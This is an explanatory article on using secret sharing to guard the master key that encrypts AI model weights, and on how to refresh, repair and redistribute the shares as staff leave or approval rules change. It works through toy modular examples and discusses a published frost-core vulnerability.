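# Moving a shared key to new holders when staff leave or approval rules change

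## How a shared key protects model weights, and what changes when staff do

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a readable copy of them can run the model, alter it or pass it on. To limit this risk, a developer encrypts the weight files. The developer then has to guard one short key instead of very large files, but must still decide who should have the key. A single keeper could steal it or lose it. With secret sharing, a long-established solution, the developer splits the key into pieces, called shares, and gives them to different people or devices, called holders, so that only an approved group can use the key. However, the shares don't change when holders resign, are promoted or fall out with their employer.

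### The layers between the holders and the files

Two keys usually protect model weights. The data key encrypts the weight files, and the master key, written k from here on, encrypts (or "wraps") the data key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the usual sequence of generating a data key on the machine that has the data, encrypting the data with it, wrapping the data key under a key that never leaves a central service, and storing the wrapped data key beside the encrypted data. Storing them together is safe because the wrapped data key is useless to anyone who cannot use the master key.

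The main reason for having two keys is size. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a 256-bit data key takes up 32 bytes. Google Cloud's key service accepts at most 64 KiB in one encryption request, which is enough for a key but far too small for a model. A developer that replaces its master key therefore has to unwrap the 32-byte data key and wrap it again, but can leave the weight files in place, unchanged.

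Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and other secrets, follows the same pattern with one more layer. According to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, an encryption key protects the stored data, a root key protects the encryption key, and an unseal key protects the root key. Vault splits the unseal key among its operators, by default into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, according to HashiCorp's *Key rotation*. When the operators replace the root key, Vault re-encrypts the encryption key with the new one but does not re-encrypt the stored data.

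### Splitting a key with a straight line

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, began from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it and no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every possible group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. That comes to 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. (One scientist who left with the key ring would oblige the others to change 252 locks.)

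Shamir's own scheme gives each holder one number. It works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Someone, usually called the dealer, chooses a line that passes through the key at x = 0 and has a random slope, then gives each holder the line's height at a different x. Any two holders can use their points to reconstruct the line and find the key.

We will use one toy example throughout. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The master key is k = 42 and the random slope is 7, so the line is f(x) = 42 + 7x. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive the shares f(1) = 49, f(2) = 56 and f(3) = 63. Any two of them can use the key, which makes this a 2-of-3 rule.

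Holders 1 and 2 recover the key by computing 2·49 − 56 = 42. The multipliers 2 and −1 come from a standard formula, given for instance in Wong, Wang and Wing's *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*. The multiplier for holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over every other participating holder j. When holders 1 and 2 work together, holder 1's multiplier is 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and holder 2's is 1/(1 − 2) = −1. Holders 2 and 3 get the multipliers 3 and −2, and recover the same key, 3·56 − 2·63 = 42. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, not on their shares, so anyone may know them, and the protocols for moving a key rely on this.

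Holder 1 learns nothing about k from the number 49, even with unlimited computing power. Holder 1 knows that k plus the slope equals 49. If the key were 10, the slope would have to be 39. If the key were 90, the slope would have to be 56, because 90 + 56 = 146, and subtracting 97 leaves 49. Each of the 97 possible keys fits with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random with equal chances, so all 97 keys are as likely as they were before holder 1 received anything.

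The modular arithmetic matters to the proof. Holder 2's share, 56, is the key k plus twice the slope. In ordinary whole numbers, holder 2 could tell from this that the key is even and, if the slope is positive, below 56. Modulo 97, an odd key fits just as well. For example, a key of 11 fits with a slope of 71, since 11 + 142 = 153, which is 56 modulo 97.

For a t-of-n rule, where any t of the n holders can recover the key, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1, and t − 1 shares still reveal nothing about the key. Real systems also need a prime far larger than 97, since anyone can try all 97 possible keys. Shamir's scheme requires the prime to exceed both the secret and the number of holders.

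### Who may use the key, and who can stop it

The approval rule, which cryptographers call an access structure, is the full list of groups that may use the key. Each group on the list is a quorum. In the example, the quorums are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Adding people to a quorum always gives another quorum, so a rule only needs to list the quorums that contain no smaller quorum.

A blocking set is a group with at least one member in every quorum. If all its members refuse, or all lose their shares, no quorum is left. Under a t-of-n rule, any n − t + 1 holders form a blocking set, because only t − 1 holders remain, one short of a quorum. Blocking takes two holders in the 2-of-3 example, two under a 4-of-5 rule, and three under a 3-of-5 rule. Desmedt and Jajodia, in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, reach the same result through logic.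 They write the rule as a formula, then swap each "and" for "or" and each "or" for "and" to get a new rule they call the dual. The example's rule, (1 and 2) or (1 and 3) or (2 and 3), becomes (1 or 2) and (1 or 3) and (2 or 3), which any two holders satisfy.

A high threshold makes theft harder but lock-out easier. Shamir favoured issuing n = 2t − 1 shares, with t needed to recover the key, so that recovering the key and blocking its recovery take the same number of shares. The organisation can lose t − 1 shares and still recover the key, and a thief with t − 1 shares learns nothing about it. The smallest useful case is the 2-of-3 rule. Wong and colleagues use the same reasoning to choose the threshold for an archive whose servers join and leave.

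### Assembling the key, or using it in pieces

A quorum can use its shares in two quite different ways, and the choice affects what a departing employee may have taken.

One way to use a shared key is to assemble it each time it is needed. Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques with a machine. Any three executives insert magnetic cards, and the machine rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque, and destroys its copy, so it contains nothing secret between uses. Vault also rebuilds its unseal key from the operators' shares, but according to HashiCorp, the server then stays unsealed until someone reseals it, it restarts, or its storage fails beyond recovery. One approval can therefore cover weeks of use. Whoever controls the machine while it assembles the key can also copy the whole key and then use it regardless of how many shares they hold.

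Threshold decryption avoids reassembling the master key. It is easiest to follow when the master key is a key pair, with a public half that wraps and a private half k that unwraps, as in the ElGamal encryption system. Unwrapping the data key requires raising a number c, stored with the wrapped key, to the power k. Holder 1 computes c⁴⁹ and holder 2 computes c⁵⁶, each on their own machine. A third machine squares c⁴⁹ and divides by c⁵⁶ to get c⁴², because 98 − 56 = 42. The system has to choose c so that its powers repeat every 97 steps, which makes exponents follow the same arithmetic as shares. The result unwraps the data key without the private half, 42, ever being on any of the three machines.

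*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines threshold schemes as those in which the parties jointly emulate a cryptographic operation without combining the key in any single place. It describes a lone party with access to the key as a point of failure for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The document invites submissions to NIST, the US standards institute, of threshold versions of several standard ciphers, including AES, which most systems use for bulk data. AES lacks the algebra that makes the ElGamal example easy to run on shares, so holders need heavier joint computation. NIST has not yet recommended any particular scheme. It scheduled 24 preview talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026, and full submissions come only after the previews.

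Threshold decryption protects only the master key. When a quorum decrypts the data key, some machine still receives it in readable form, because that machine must decrypt the weights before loading them.

### Seven changes and what each asks of the shares

A share is a number on someone's device, and it remains a valid point on the line even if that person changes jobs or leaves. HashiCorp's *Rekey the server and rotate its encryption key* lists three occasions for issuing new shares: a person joins or leaves, the security team wants a different number of shares or a different threshold, or a compliance rule requires regular change. Wong and colleagues add cases where a holder becomes unavailable or an attacker permanently compromises one. Seven events are worth distinguishing for a company whose holders are named people.

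- Someone leaves on good terms. Suppose it is holder 3. Holders 1 and 2 can still use the key, but the pair has no spare, so losing either share loses the key. The share 63 also still works. Shamir remarks that a piece counts as deleted only when the departing executive has made it inaccessible even to himself, and colleagues can rarely check that. The organisation needs a share for a successor, and it needs 63 either destroyed or made useless by a change to everyone else's shares.
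- Someone leaves on bad terms. The arithmetic is the same, with the difference that the organisation must assume the worst about 63. Whoever has it needs one more share, where an outsider needs two. Holders 1 and 2 should replace their shares quickly and destroy the old ones. If holders 2 and 3 leave together and cooperate, they can compute 42 on their own, and no change to the shares helps.
- A holder loses a share. If the device is at the bottom of a lake, the remaining holders only have to restore the missing spare. If nobody knows where it is, they should treat the loss as a hostile departure.
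- A new holder joins. The line has room for more points, and holder 4 would receive f(4) = 70 while the others keep what they have. But the rule has now become 2-of-4, so half the holders suffice where two thirds did before. Desmedt and Jajodia give the case of an organisation that decides by a majority of its members: as it grows the threshold has to grow too, and a fourth point on the old line cannot supply that.
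- A holder wins promotion. If the new post carries no share, this is a departure and an arrival. If it carries more weight, Shamir's device is to give senior people several points. His company president gets three, each vice-president two and each executive one, under a rule of any three points. The threshold has to leave room for this. A second point for holder 1 in the 2-of-3 example would let holder 1 use the key alone.
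- The threshold changes. Raising it from two to three means replacing the line with a curve, for example 42 + 5x + 3x², which gives the shares 50, 64 and 84. Every holder needs a new share. Every holder also has to destroy the old one, since 49 and 56 still yield 42 for as long as both exist. Lowering the threshold likewise calls for new shares all round.
- A new body gains a say. Suppose the board wants any release of the key to need two of the three existing holders and one of two directors.

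Giving some people extra points under a single threshold cannot implement the board's rule. Suppose each existing holder has s points, each director has d, and the threshold is T. Three existing holders without a director must fail, so 3s < T. Two holders and a director must succeed, so 2s + d ≥ T. Together these imply that s + 2d > T, so one holder with both directors would pass, which the rule forbids. Varying the number of points within either group fails too, because averaging the points in each group leads to the same contradiction.

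The remedy is to split the key before sharing it. For example, a key of 42 can be split into 30 and 12. The 30 is shared among the existing holders along a new line, such as 30 + 20x, and each director gets the 12. Two holders recover 30 from their new shares of 50 and 70, and a director adds 12 to get the key. Neither the holders nor the directors can recover it alone. All the old shares must be destroyed, because holders could still use them to recover the key without the board. The two directors together now form a blocking set.

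An attacker can also force a rule change. Desmedt and Jajodia describe an enemy who has permanently taken over two holders and is close to taking over two more. The remaining holders can renew their shares and leave out the captured pair, but under the old threshold two further captures may be enough to use the key, so they need a rule that requires more of the remaining holders to approve.

### Three answers

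The simplest way to make any of these changes is to rebuild the key on one machine, draw a new line and hand out new shares. Wong and colleagues call this trivial and insecure, because an attacker who controls that machine sees the key. There are three more careful methods.

A developer can keep the master key and replace its shares. Refresh gives the same holders new shares under the same rule, while redistribution creates shares for different holders or a different rule. The holders do this among themselves, hoping never to assemble the key or change the data key and encrypted weights it protects. Alternatively, the developer can re-wrap the data key by making a new master key, splitting it, and using it to wrap the data key again. The developer hopes this will leave departed staff with shares of a retired key and avoid re-encryption, the much larger job of encrypting the weight files again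 under a new data key. A third option is to keep the master key inside tamper-resistant hardware and change the list of people who may approve its use, hoping that nobody ever has a piece of the key to take away.

None of the three can take back weights or a data key that someone has already copied unencrypted. Someone with readable weights needs no key, and someone with the data key can decrypt any copy of the files encrypted under it, whatever has since happened to the master key and its shares. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* warns that replacing the wrapping key does not re-encrypt the data, change the data keys, or reduce the harm from a data key that has already leaked.

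## Renewing the shares while the holders stay the same

Proactive secret sharing replaces every share at regular intervals while the master key, the holders and the approval rule stay the same. Cryptographers designed it to protect against break-ins rather than resignations, so it suits some staff changes much better than others.

### An attacker who moves from holder to holder

A 2-of-3 rule stops a thief who has one share, but it doesn't limit how long the thief can take to get a second. A thief who copies holder 1's share this year and holder 2's three years later can use the key, even if holder 1 cleaned the infected machine long before.

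*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) first described this threat. In its model, viruses move through a network in rounds. In each round, an attacker with unlimited computing power infects more machines, and the defenders find and clean infected ones at the same rate. The attacker controls only a fixed fraction of the machines at any moment, but over time may have controlled every one of them. If the shares never change, the attacker can keep each one it steals until it has enough to recover the key.

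Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues applied the idea to a shared key in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995). They divide the key's life into periods, called epochs here, and have the holders replace their shares at the start of each one. An attacker then has to collect a full quorum's shares within one epoch. In their example of a secret that has to last five years, weekly refreshes cut the time available for breaking into enough machines from five years to one week. An attacker who wants to destroy the key also has only one epoch to corrupt the shares of a whole blocking set.

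Herzberg and colleagues propose refreshing the shares instead of changing the secret every week because some secrets cannot change. Their examples are certification keys, medical records and Coca-Cola's formula. A master key that only wraps a data key does not really belong on that list, since its owner can make a new one and re-wrap the data key. For model weights, refreshing the shares is therefore worthwhile only if it is easier or safer than replacing the master key.

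### Adding a sharing of zero

Adding two lines adds their heights at every point, so if the holders add a line that passes through zero at x = 0, every share changes but the key does not. Herzberg and colleagues simplified this step from Ostrovsky and Yung's protocol.

1. Each holder picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at x = 0 is zero. Under a 2-of-3 rule, this is a line through the origin, so the holder only picks a slope.
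2. Each holder computes the height of that line at every other holder's position and sends it privately. These heights are the subshares.
3. Each holder adds up all the subshares, including the one from their own line, and adds the total to their old share.
4. Each holder erases the old share, the subshares and the random slope, and keeps only the new share.

In the toy example, the shares of 42 are 49, 56 and 63, all modulo 97. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 pick the slopes 2, 5 and 3.

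| Holder | Old share | From holder 1 (2x) | From holder 2 (5x) | From holder 3 (3x) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 76 |
| 3 | 63 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 93 |

The three lines sum to 10x, so the shares now lie on 42 + 17x. Holders 1 and 2 recover the key as before, since 2·59 − 76 = 42. Nobody assembled the key during the renewal, and it still unwraps the data key.

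Suppose a thief copied 49 from holder 1 before the refresh and 76 from holder 2 after it. The usual formula gives 2·49 − 76 = 22, which differs from the key by twice the total slope, and the thief doesn't know that slope. Each of the 97 possible keys fits the two stolen numbers with exactly one pair of old and new slopes, so the thief has learned nothing about the key. Old shares are harmless only if the holders erase them. Blockchain Commons' developer tutorial *Resharing Shares* notes that a refresh does not revoke earlier shares.

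Every holder contributes a slope so that no single person knows the total. If one person chose the whole 10x, that person could turn any old share into the matching new one and undo the refresh for a thief who held old shares. Some software allows this risk. frost-core, the Zcash Foundation's open-source library for joint signing with Shamir shares, lets the participants generate the zero-sharings together or have a trusted dealer hand them out.

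Herzberg and colleagues count a machine that the attacker controls during a refresh as captured in both the epoch before and the epoch after, because the attacker can read both the old and new shares. In the table, holder 1's machine has 49 and 59 at the same time. It also receives the subshares 5 and 3, the other two holders' slopes, so an attacker inside it learns the total slope of 10. If the same attacker had copied 63 from holder 3 a month earlier, that share and holder 1's old 49 would yield the key. The refresh would offer no protection in this case, because by this count the attacker would have captured two holders in the earlier epoch.

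### Catching a holder who cheats

This works if everyone follows the steps. If holder 2 secretly used 4 + 5x instead of 5x, the new shares would encode 46. Once the holders erased the old shares, they could no longer unwrap the data key.

The remedy is for each holder to publish a commitment to their polynomial. Herzberg and colleagues use a scheme by Paul Feldman. To illustrate it with the toy numbers, take the prime 389, which is 4·97 + 1, and the number 16, whose powers modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps. Holder 2, having chosen the slope 5, publishes 16⁵, which is 221 modulo 389. Holder 3 privately receives the subshare 15 and compares 16¹⁵ with 221³. Both are 278 modulo 389, so the subshare fits the published slope. If holder 2 had cheated by using 4 + 5x, the subshare would have been 19, and 16¹⁹ is 193, which doesn't match. The check assumes that the constant term is zero, so it catches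 a nonzero constant term, which would change the key.

With real key sizes, nobody can feasibly work back from 221 to 5. The secrecy therefore holds only against attackers with limited computing power, whereas Shamir's is unconditional. Feldman's scheme also publishes the number raised to the power of the key, which reveals a little about the key. In the ElGamal arrangement, that value is the public half of the master key, which anyone may know. In other settings, Herzberg and colleagues recommend either encoding the secret first or using a scheme by Torben Pedersen, whose commitments reveal nothing about the secret.

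A failed check leads to a dispute, because only the recipient sees the bad subshare and the recipient could be lying. Each dealer has already broadcast the encrypted subshares, along with the commitments and a signature. To settle the dispute, the accused dealer publishes the subshare and the random values used to encrypt it. Everyone can then encrypt it again, compare the result with the original broadcast, and repeat the commitment check. If both checks pass, the accuser is at fault. The honest holders reach the same list of offenders and leave their polynomials out of the sum. If holder 2 were at fault, the others would add only 2x + 3x, and the shares would lie on 42 + 12x. Malformed, missing or duplicate messages don't need this procedure, since everyone can see them.

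The guarantees hold only if the attacker controls at most t − 1 holders in an epoch, and t − 1 must be less than half of n so that enough honest holders remain to form a quorum. The 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 rules satisfy this, but a 4-of-5 rule does not, because t − 1 is then three of the five holders. Herzberg and colleagues also assume a common clock and a broadcast channel on which the attacker can listen and insert messages but cannot alter or block those of honest holders. Their theorems do not cover an attacker who can do more than this, and the 1995 conference paper omits the proofs.

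They also assume that a reboot expels the attacker. This requires some trust in the system's managers, who must install the right programs and public keys but never see a secret. Rebooting does not solve the problem of a disloyal employee. A company can clean a compromised laptop so that its owner can hold a share safely again, but a person who intends to sell their share will still intend to in the next epoch, when they receive a new one. Refresh helps against disloyal people only when the company also stops giving new shares to those it distrusts.

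Holders also need private channels for their subshares. A thief who copies a holder's decryption key could read the subshares sent to that holder in every later refresh, so the holders begin each update by replacing their communication keys. Each holder announces a new public key, signed with the old private key. A thief with the old private key can sign a rival announcement, but the real holder's announcement also goes out, and the two conflicting messages prove the break-in to everyone.

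### Restoring a lost share

Shares can also be lost when someone wipes or replaces a machine, or when a holder misses a refresh and their old number no longer fits the new line. Without repairs, the spare shares would run out.

A corrupted share is harder to detect than a missing one, because its holder may not know it is wrong until a quorum needs it. Herzberg and colleagues have every holder store a commitment to each holder's current share. At each update, the holders broadcast their lists of commitments, accept the majority's version, and mark for repair any holder whose own entry differs from it.

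Holders 1 and 2 can restore holder 3's lost share by disguising their own shares and sending them to holder 3. If they sent the shares undisguised, holder 3 could also calculate the key. They disguise the shares with lines that pass through zero at x = 3 instead of x = 0. After the refresh, the shares of holders 1 and 2 are 59 and 76. Suppose holder 1 picks 4(x − 3), holder 2 picks 6(x − 3), and they exchange subshares as before. The two lines add up to 10(x − 3), which takes 20 from holder 1's share and 10 from holder 2's. They send holder 3 the results, 39 and 66. The line through those two points has height 93 at x = 3, which is the lost share. Its height at x = 0 is 12, from which holder 3 learns nothing about the key, 42.

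Holder 3 gets back the same share as before, so if someone stole the old device, the thief has a valid copy that only a refresh will make useless. In each update, the full protocol therefore has the holders replace their communication keys, then recover lost shares, then refresh all the shares.

At least t holders have to help rebuild a lost share. If t − 1 holders could construct a share for someone else, they would have t shares between them and could recover the key (Laing and Stinson, 2018, *A survey and refinement of repairable threshold schemes*). A company with too few holders left to use the key therefore also has too few to replace a lost share. Laing and Stinson also describe a simpler scheme that prepares for losses in advance. The dealer splits each share into further shares and spreads them among the holders, so a holder who loses a share only has to collect the pieces. Each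 holder has to store n + 1 numbers instead of one, and the scheme needs a dealer at the start, whereas the 1995 recovery protocol needs only the holders.

### Adding and leaving out people at the same threshold

The recovery step also works for someone who has never had a share. If the helpers use lines that pass through zero at x = 4, a newcomer in position 4 can calculate 42 + 17·4, which is 110, or 13 modulo 97. Stinson and Wei (2016), in *Combinatorial Repairability for Threshold Schemes*, trace one repair method to an "enrollment protocol" that earlier researchers devised for adding a holder without the dealer. Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic-FROST*, also treat adding a participant as jointly producing a new share. Any quorum able to use the key can therefore create a share for anyone it chooses, unless the software or the company's procedures prevent it.

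Leaving someone out is simpler. If holders 1 and 2 refresh without holder 3, holder 3 gets no subshares, and the old share of 63 no longer works with the new ones. Combining it with holder 1's new share of 59 gives 57 instead of the key, 42. According to the comments in docs.rs' *frost-core 3.0.0*, a refresh that omits some participants effectively removes them, as long as at least the threshold number take part. The two remaining holders then have a 2-of-2 rule, with no spare share and no honest majority if one of them cheats.

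Together, the two steps can handle an ordinary replacement. Holders 1 and 2 give a successor the share for x = 4, and then holders 1, 2 and 4 refresh without holder 3. The company again has a 2-of-3 rule, with the same key and a new third holder. The successor should take a new position because a successor at holder 3's position would have the same share as holder 3 until the refresh.

### Why a refresh cannot change the threshold

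Refresh keeps the threshold because the zero-sharings have the same degree as the polynomial that hides the key. Choosing zero-sharings of a lower degree would not lower the threshold, but until September 2025 frost-core let users try this. Its function for refreshing shares accepted a setting called min_signers, the number of holders needed to sign, without checking it against the group's existing threshold.

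GitHub's *GHSA-WGQ8-VR6R-MQXM* (2025) describes the effects of refreshing with a smaller setting, a problem that the security firm BlockSec reported. The refresh did not lower the threshold, so the original number of holders could still sign but fewer could not. It could, however, weaken the protection of the participants' shares. The maintainers "have not determined the exact security implications" and found it simpler to make the software validate the setting. They strongly recommend that any group that refreshed with a smaller setting move to a new key, because installing the corrected version does not restore its security.

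NVD's *CVE-2025-58359 Detail* (2025), the US government's vulnerability database entry, lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.0 as affected and version 2.2.0 as fixed. It shows GitHub's severity score of 6.0 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-58359* (2025) gives 6.5 under an older scoring system. Both scores mean medium severity, but neither can reflect an effect that the maintainers had not worked out.

A small example, not taken from these advisories, shows how bad the effect can be. Under a 3-of-5 rule with the curve 42 + 5x + 3x², holders 1 and 2 have the shares 50 and 64. The five holders then refresh with straight lines that sum to 10x, as if the threshold were two. The new curve is 42 + 15x + 3x², and holders 3 and 4 have the new shares 17 and 53. The x² term has not changed, so signing still takes three holders, as the maintainers found.

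Suppose an attacker copied the shares of holders 1 and 2 before this refresh and those of holders 3 and 4 after it. That is two shares in each epoch, one short of a quorum both times, which a proper refresh would withstand. Write the old curve as k + ax + bx² and the total of the added lines as dx. The attacker knows that, modulo 97:

- k + a + b = 50
- k + 2a + 4b = 64
- k + 3(a + d) + 9b = 17
- k + 4(a + d) + 16b = 53

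These are four equations in four unknowns. The first two give k = 36 + 2b, and the last two give k = 12b − 91. Setting them equal gives 10b = 127 ≡ 30 (mod 97), so b = 3 and k = 42. The attacker now has the key, despite never holding a quorum of shares from any single epoch.

A correct refresh would have added dx + cx², with c also random. The attacker would then have four equations in five unknowns, and each of the 97 possible keys would fit the stolen shares in exactly one way. The faulty refresh is even weaker against an attacker who compromises the same holder before and after it. Subtracting holder 1's old share from the new one, 60 − 50, gives d = 10, and the attacker can then convert every other new share into an old one. Old shares from holders 1 and 2 and new shares from holders 1 and 3 would be enough to recover the key. A later refresh cannot undo a successful theft, which supports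 the advice to change the key.

In version 3.0.0 of frost-core, which implements the FROST signing scheme, a refresh can't change the threshold. The code rejects any refresh setting that doesn't match the existing threshold, and the limit is documented in its comments. Blockchain Commons, however, lists raising or lowering the threshold among the changes FROST allows through repair and refresh, then refers readers to frost-core's refresh functions, which allow neither. It does warn that these features remain experimental until they have had a full security review.

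Cimatti and colleagues point out that the threshold can still be lowered by one if all participants are given the same extra share. On the curve 42 + 5x + 3x², the point at x = 6 has height 83. If all five holders know that number, any two of them have three points between them and can recover the key. Cimatti and colleagues caution that it is hard to assess the security of combining separate techniques for adding people, removing them and changing the threshold. They instead built on CHURP, a protocol that can change the holders and the threshold together while the key stays the same.

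## Moving the key to new holders or a new rule without assembling it

Refresh, repair and enrolment each make one kind of change, so a company that needs several has to run them in sequence. In 1997 Desmedt and Jajodia described redistribution, a single protocol that can change the holders, the threshold and the form of the approval rule together. The old holders never assemble the key, and the new holders may all be newcomers. If the master key is a key pair, its public half stays the same, so anyone who wraps data keys with it can keep using it.

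Desmedt and Jajodia cite the United Nations, whose membership has multiplied since its foundation, as an example of an organisation that outgrows its threshold. They also describe databases in which several machines hold copies of the same data and need a majority vote to perform a critical operation. If too many machines fail, no majority remains and the system halts. Dynamic voting lets a group of working machines adjust the votes so that the machines outside it can no longer form a majority. A company similarly needs to adjust its approval rule after a round of resignations.

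### Sharing each share again

In redistribution, each old holder splits their own share among the new holders under the new rule, as if that share were itself a secret. Each new holder then combines the pieces they receive into a new share, using the multipliers that the old holders would have used to recover the key. Wong and colleagues give a three-step protocol for Shamir's scheme.

1. A quorum of old holders agrees to act. Each of them picks a random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is their own share and whose degree is one less than the new threshold. They send each new holder a subshare, the polynomial's height at that holder's position, over a private channel.
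2. Each new holder multiplies every subshare by its sender's multiplier and adds up the results. The total is the new share.
3. The old holders erase their old shares and all the subshares they dealt.

Suppose the company in the toy example wants to go from a 2-of-3 rule to a 3-of-4 rule. The key is 42, the old shares are 49, 56 and 63, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. Holders 1 and 2 act, with the multipliers 2 and −1. The protocol doesn't require anyone outside the acting quorum to take part, so holder 3 may have resigned or be on holiday. Because the new threshold is three, each acting holder needs a curve instead of a straight line. Holder 1 picks 49 + 3x + 5x² and holder 2 picks 56 + 10x + 2x².

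| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | New holder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subshare from old holder 1 | 57 | 75 | 6 | 44 |
| Subshare from old holder 2 | 68 | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| New share (twice the first, minus the second) | 46 | 66 | 5 | 57 |

For holders in positions 1, 2 and 3, the standard formula gives multipliers 3, −3 and 1, so the holders recover the key by computing 3·46 − 3·66 + 5 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97. Any other three holders can do the same. For example, holders 2, 3 and 4 have multipliers 6, −8 and 3, and 6·66 − 8·5 + 3·57 = 527, which is also 42 modulo 97. If the holders use threshold decryption, they never need to compute this sum in one place.

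The four new shares lie on the curve 42 − 4x + 8x². The −4 is 2·3 − 10 and the 8 is 2·5 − 2, so both coefficients come from the random numbers holders 1 and 2 just chose, and the old slope of 7 is gone. The faulty frost-core refresh, by contrast, left the x² term of the old curve in place, which let an attacker combine shares from both epochs.

A thief who has holder 3's old share of 63 and the new shares 46 and 66 is one share short under both the old rule and the new one. The thief knows one equation about the old line and two about the new curve, but there are four unknowns: the key, the old slope and the two new coefficients. Each of the 97 possible keys fits the equations in exactly one way. The subshares that new holders 1 and 2 received do not help, because two points on a curve give no information about its height at zero. Wong and colleagues prove in general that an attacker with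 too few old shares and too few new ones cannot recover the key.

Lowering the threshold requires no special precautions. If three of the new holders later deal straight lines instead of curves, any two of the next holders will be able to use the key. A refresh is a redistribution to the same people under the same rule.

Every acting holder must send a message to every new one, which makes eight messages in this example. If six of eleven holders passed a key to thirteen successors, they would send 78. Martin, Safavi-Naini and Wang (1999), in *Bounds and techniques for efficient redistribution of secret shares*, gave the problem a formal model and looked for the least traffic it allows. Martin (2005) summarises the results in *Dynamic access policies for unconditionally secure secret sharing schemes*. For two of the classes of scheme he lists, the minimum is at least the larger of the smallest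 old quorum's size and the number of new holders, and at most the product of the two. Here the minimum is between four and eight. Either figure is trivial with 32-byte keys and a handful of staff, so the difficulty is getting the right people online with working private channels.

The three steps also assume that the old holders are honest. If holder 1 dealt pieces of some number other than 49, the new shares would encode the wrong key. Wong and colleagues set out to prevent this with extra checks.

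### Why the order of the sums does not matter

The table illustrates Desmedt and Jajodia's proof. Combining the subshares in the first row with the new holders' multipliers gives 3·57 − 3·75 + 6 = −48, which is 49 modulo 97, holder 1's old share. The second row gives 56 in the same way. Combining 49 and 56 with the old multipliers then gives 2·49 − 56 = 42. This last step is forbidden because it brings the old shares together.

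The new holders do the same sums in the opposite order. They first multiply the entries in each column by the old multipliers, 2 and −1, and add the results to get the new shares. Later they multiply the new shares in the bottom row by the new multipliers, 3, −3 and 1, and add the results. Both orders add up the same products, so both give 42.

In symbols, let B be the acting quorum of old holders, with multipliers bᵢ and shares sᵢ, and let B′ be a quorum of new holders, with multipliers cⱼ. Write sᵢⱼ for the subshare that old holder i sends to new holder j. Then

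k = Σᵢ bᵢ sᵢ = Σᵢ bᵢ (Σⱼ cⱼ sᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ cⱼ (Σᵢ bᵢ sᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ cⱼ s′ⱼ

where s′ⱼ is holder j's new share. The second equality holds because each old holder shared sᵢ under the new rule. The third swaps the two sums.

The swap depends on a property that Desmedt and Jajodia call linearity. In a linear scheme, the key is a weighted sum of the shares of any quorum, and the weights depend only on who is in the quorum. A weight can be a number or any other operation that gives the same result whether it is applied to a sum or to each part before adding. Shamir's scheme is linear, and its multipliers are the weights. A scheme that gets the key by hashing two passwords together is not linear, because hashing pieces of the passwords does not produce pieces that add up to the hash.

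The theorem has four conditions. The old scheme must be linear. Each old holder must have a linear scheme for sharing their own share under the new rule. Addition must give the same result in any order. Applying an old weight and then a new one must give the same result as applying suitable counterparts in the opposite order. With plain numbers, this last condition is just 2·3 = 3·2, but it isn't automatic when a share is a list of numbers, because a weight then acts on the whole list.

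A group of new holders too small to use the key learns nothing about it from the protocol, and a new quorum learns the key and nothing else. Desmedt and Jajodia state these two results as corollaries, without full proofs for lack of space. A further corollary specifies which old holders must carry out the erasure in step 3 for the old shares to become useless.

### Rules that no threshold can express

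The theorem applies to many approval rules besides thresholds, because they also have linear schemes. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) shows how to build a linear scheme for any rule in which adding people to a quorum gives another quorum. The method is to write the rule as a formula and pass the key down the formula one operator at a time.

- At an "or", each branch receives the whole value.
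- At an "and", the value is split into random numbers that add up to it, one for each branch.
- At "any t of these", Shamir's scheme divides the value among the branches.

Their example is a secret that A and B can recover together, as can C and D, but no other pair can. Weighted votes fail here, as they did for the board's rule, because whichever of A and B has more votes could use the key with whichever of C and D has more. The rule is easy to implement as the formula (A and B) or (C and D). If the key is 42 and shares are added modulo 97, A and B could receive 30 and 12, while C and D could receive 50 and 89, which add up to 139, or 42 modulo 97.

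Desmedt and Jajodia prove that their theorem's conditions all hold for Benaloh and Leichter's schemes, as they do for the usual threshold schemes. A company can therefore move a key straight from a 2-of-3 rule to a rule that a board might want, such as one board member together with any two of three security staff. Splitting 42 directly, as in the earlier example, requires somebody who knows it, whereas redistribution lets the old holders split their own shares.

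Holders 1 and 2 act again. Holder 1 splits 49 into 20 and 29, and holder 2 splits 56 into 30 and 26. The first part of each split goes to the board and the second to the security staff. Any two of the three staff must be enough, so each old holder shares the second part along a straight line. Holder 1 uses 29 + 4x and holder 2 uses 26 + 9x.

| | Board | Staff 1 | Staff 2 | Staff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
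| Subshare from old holder 1 | 20 | 33 | 37 | 41 |
| Subshare from old holder 2 | 30 | 35 | 44 | 53 |
| New share (twice the first, minus the second) | 10 | 31 | 30 | 29 |

The board's share is 10. The staff's shares lie on the line 32 − x, so any two of them can recover 32. Staff 1 and 2 do so by computing 2·31 − 30. Adding the board's 10 gives the key. All three staff together know only that the key is 32 plus a number they have never seen, which leaves 97 possibilities. If several board members may act, each receives the same two subshares and ends up with the same 10, so the whole board together still knows nothing about the key.

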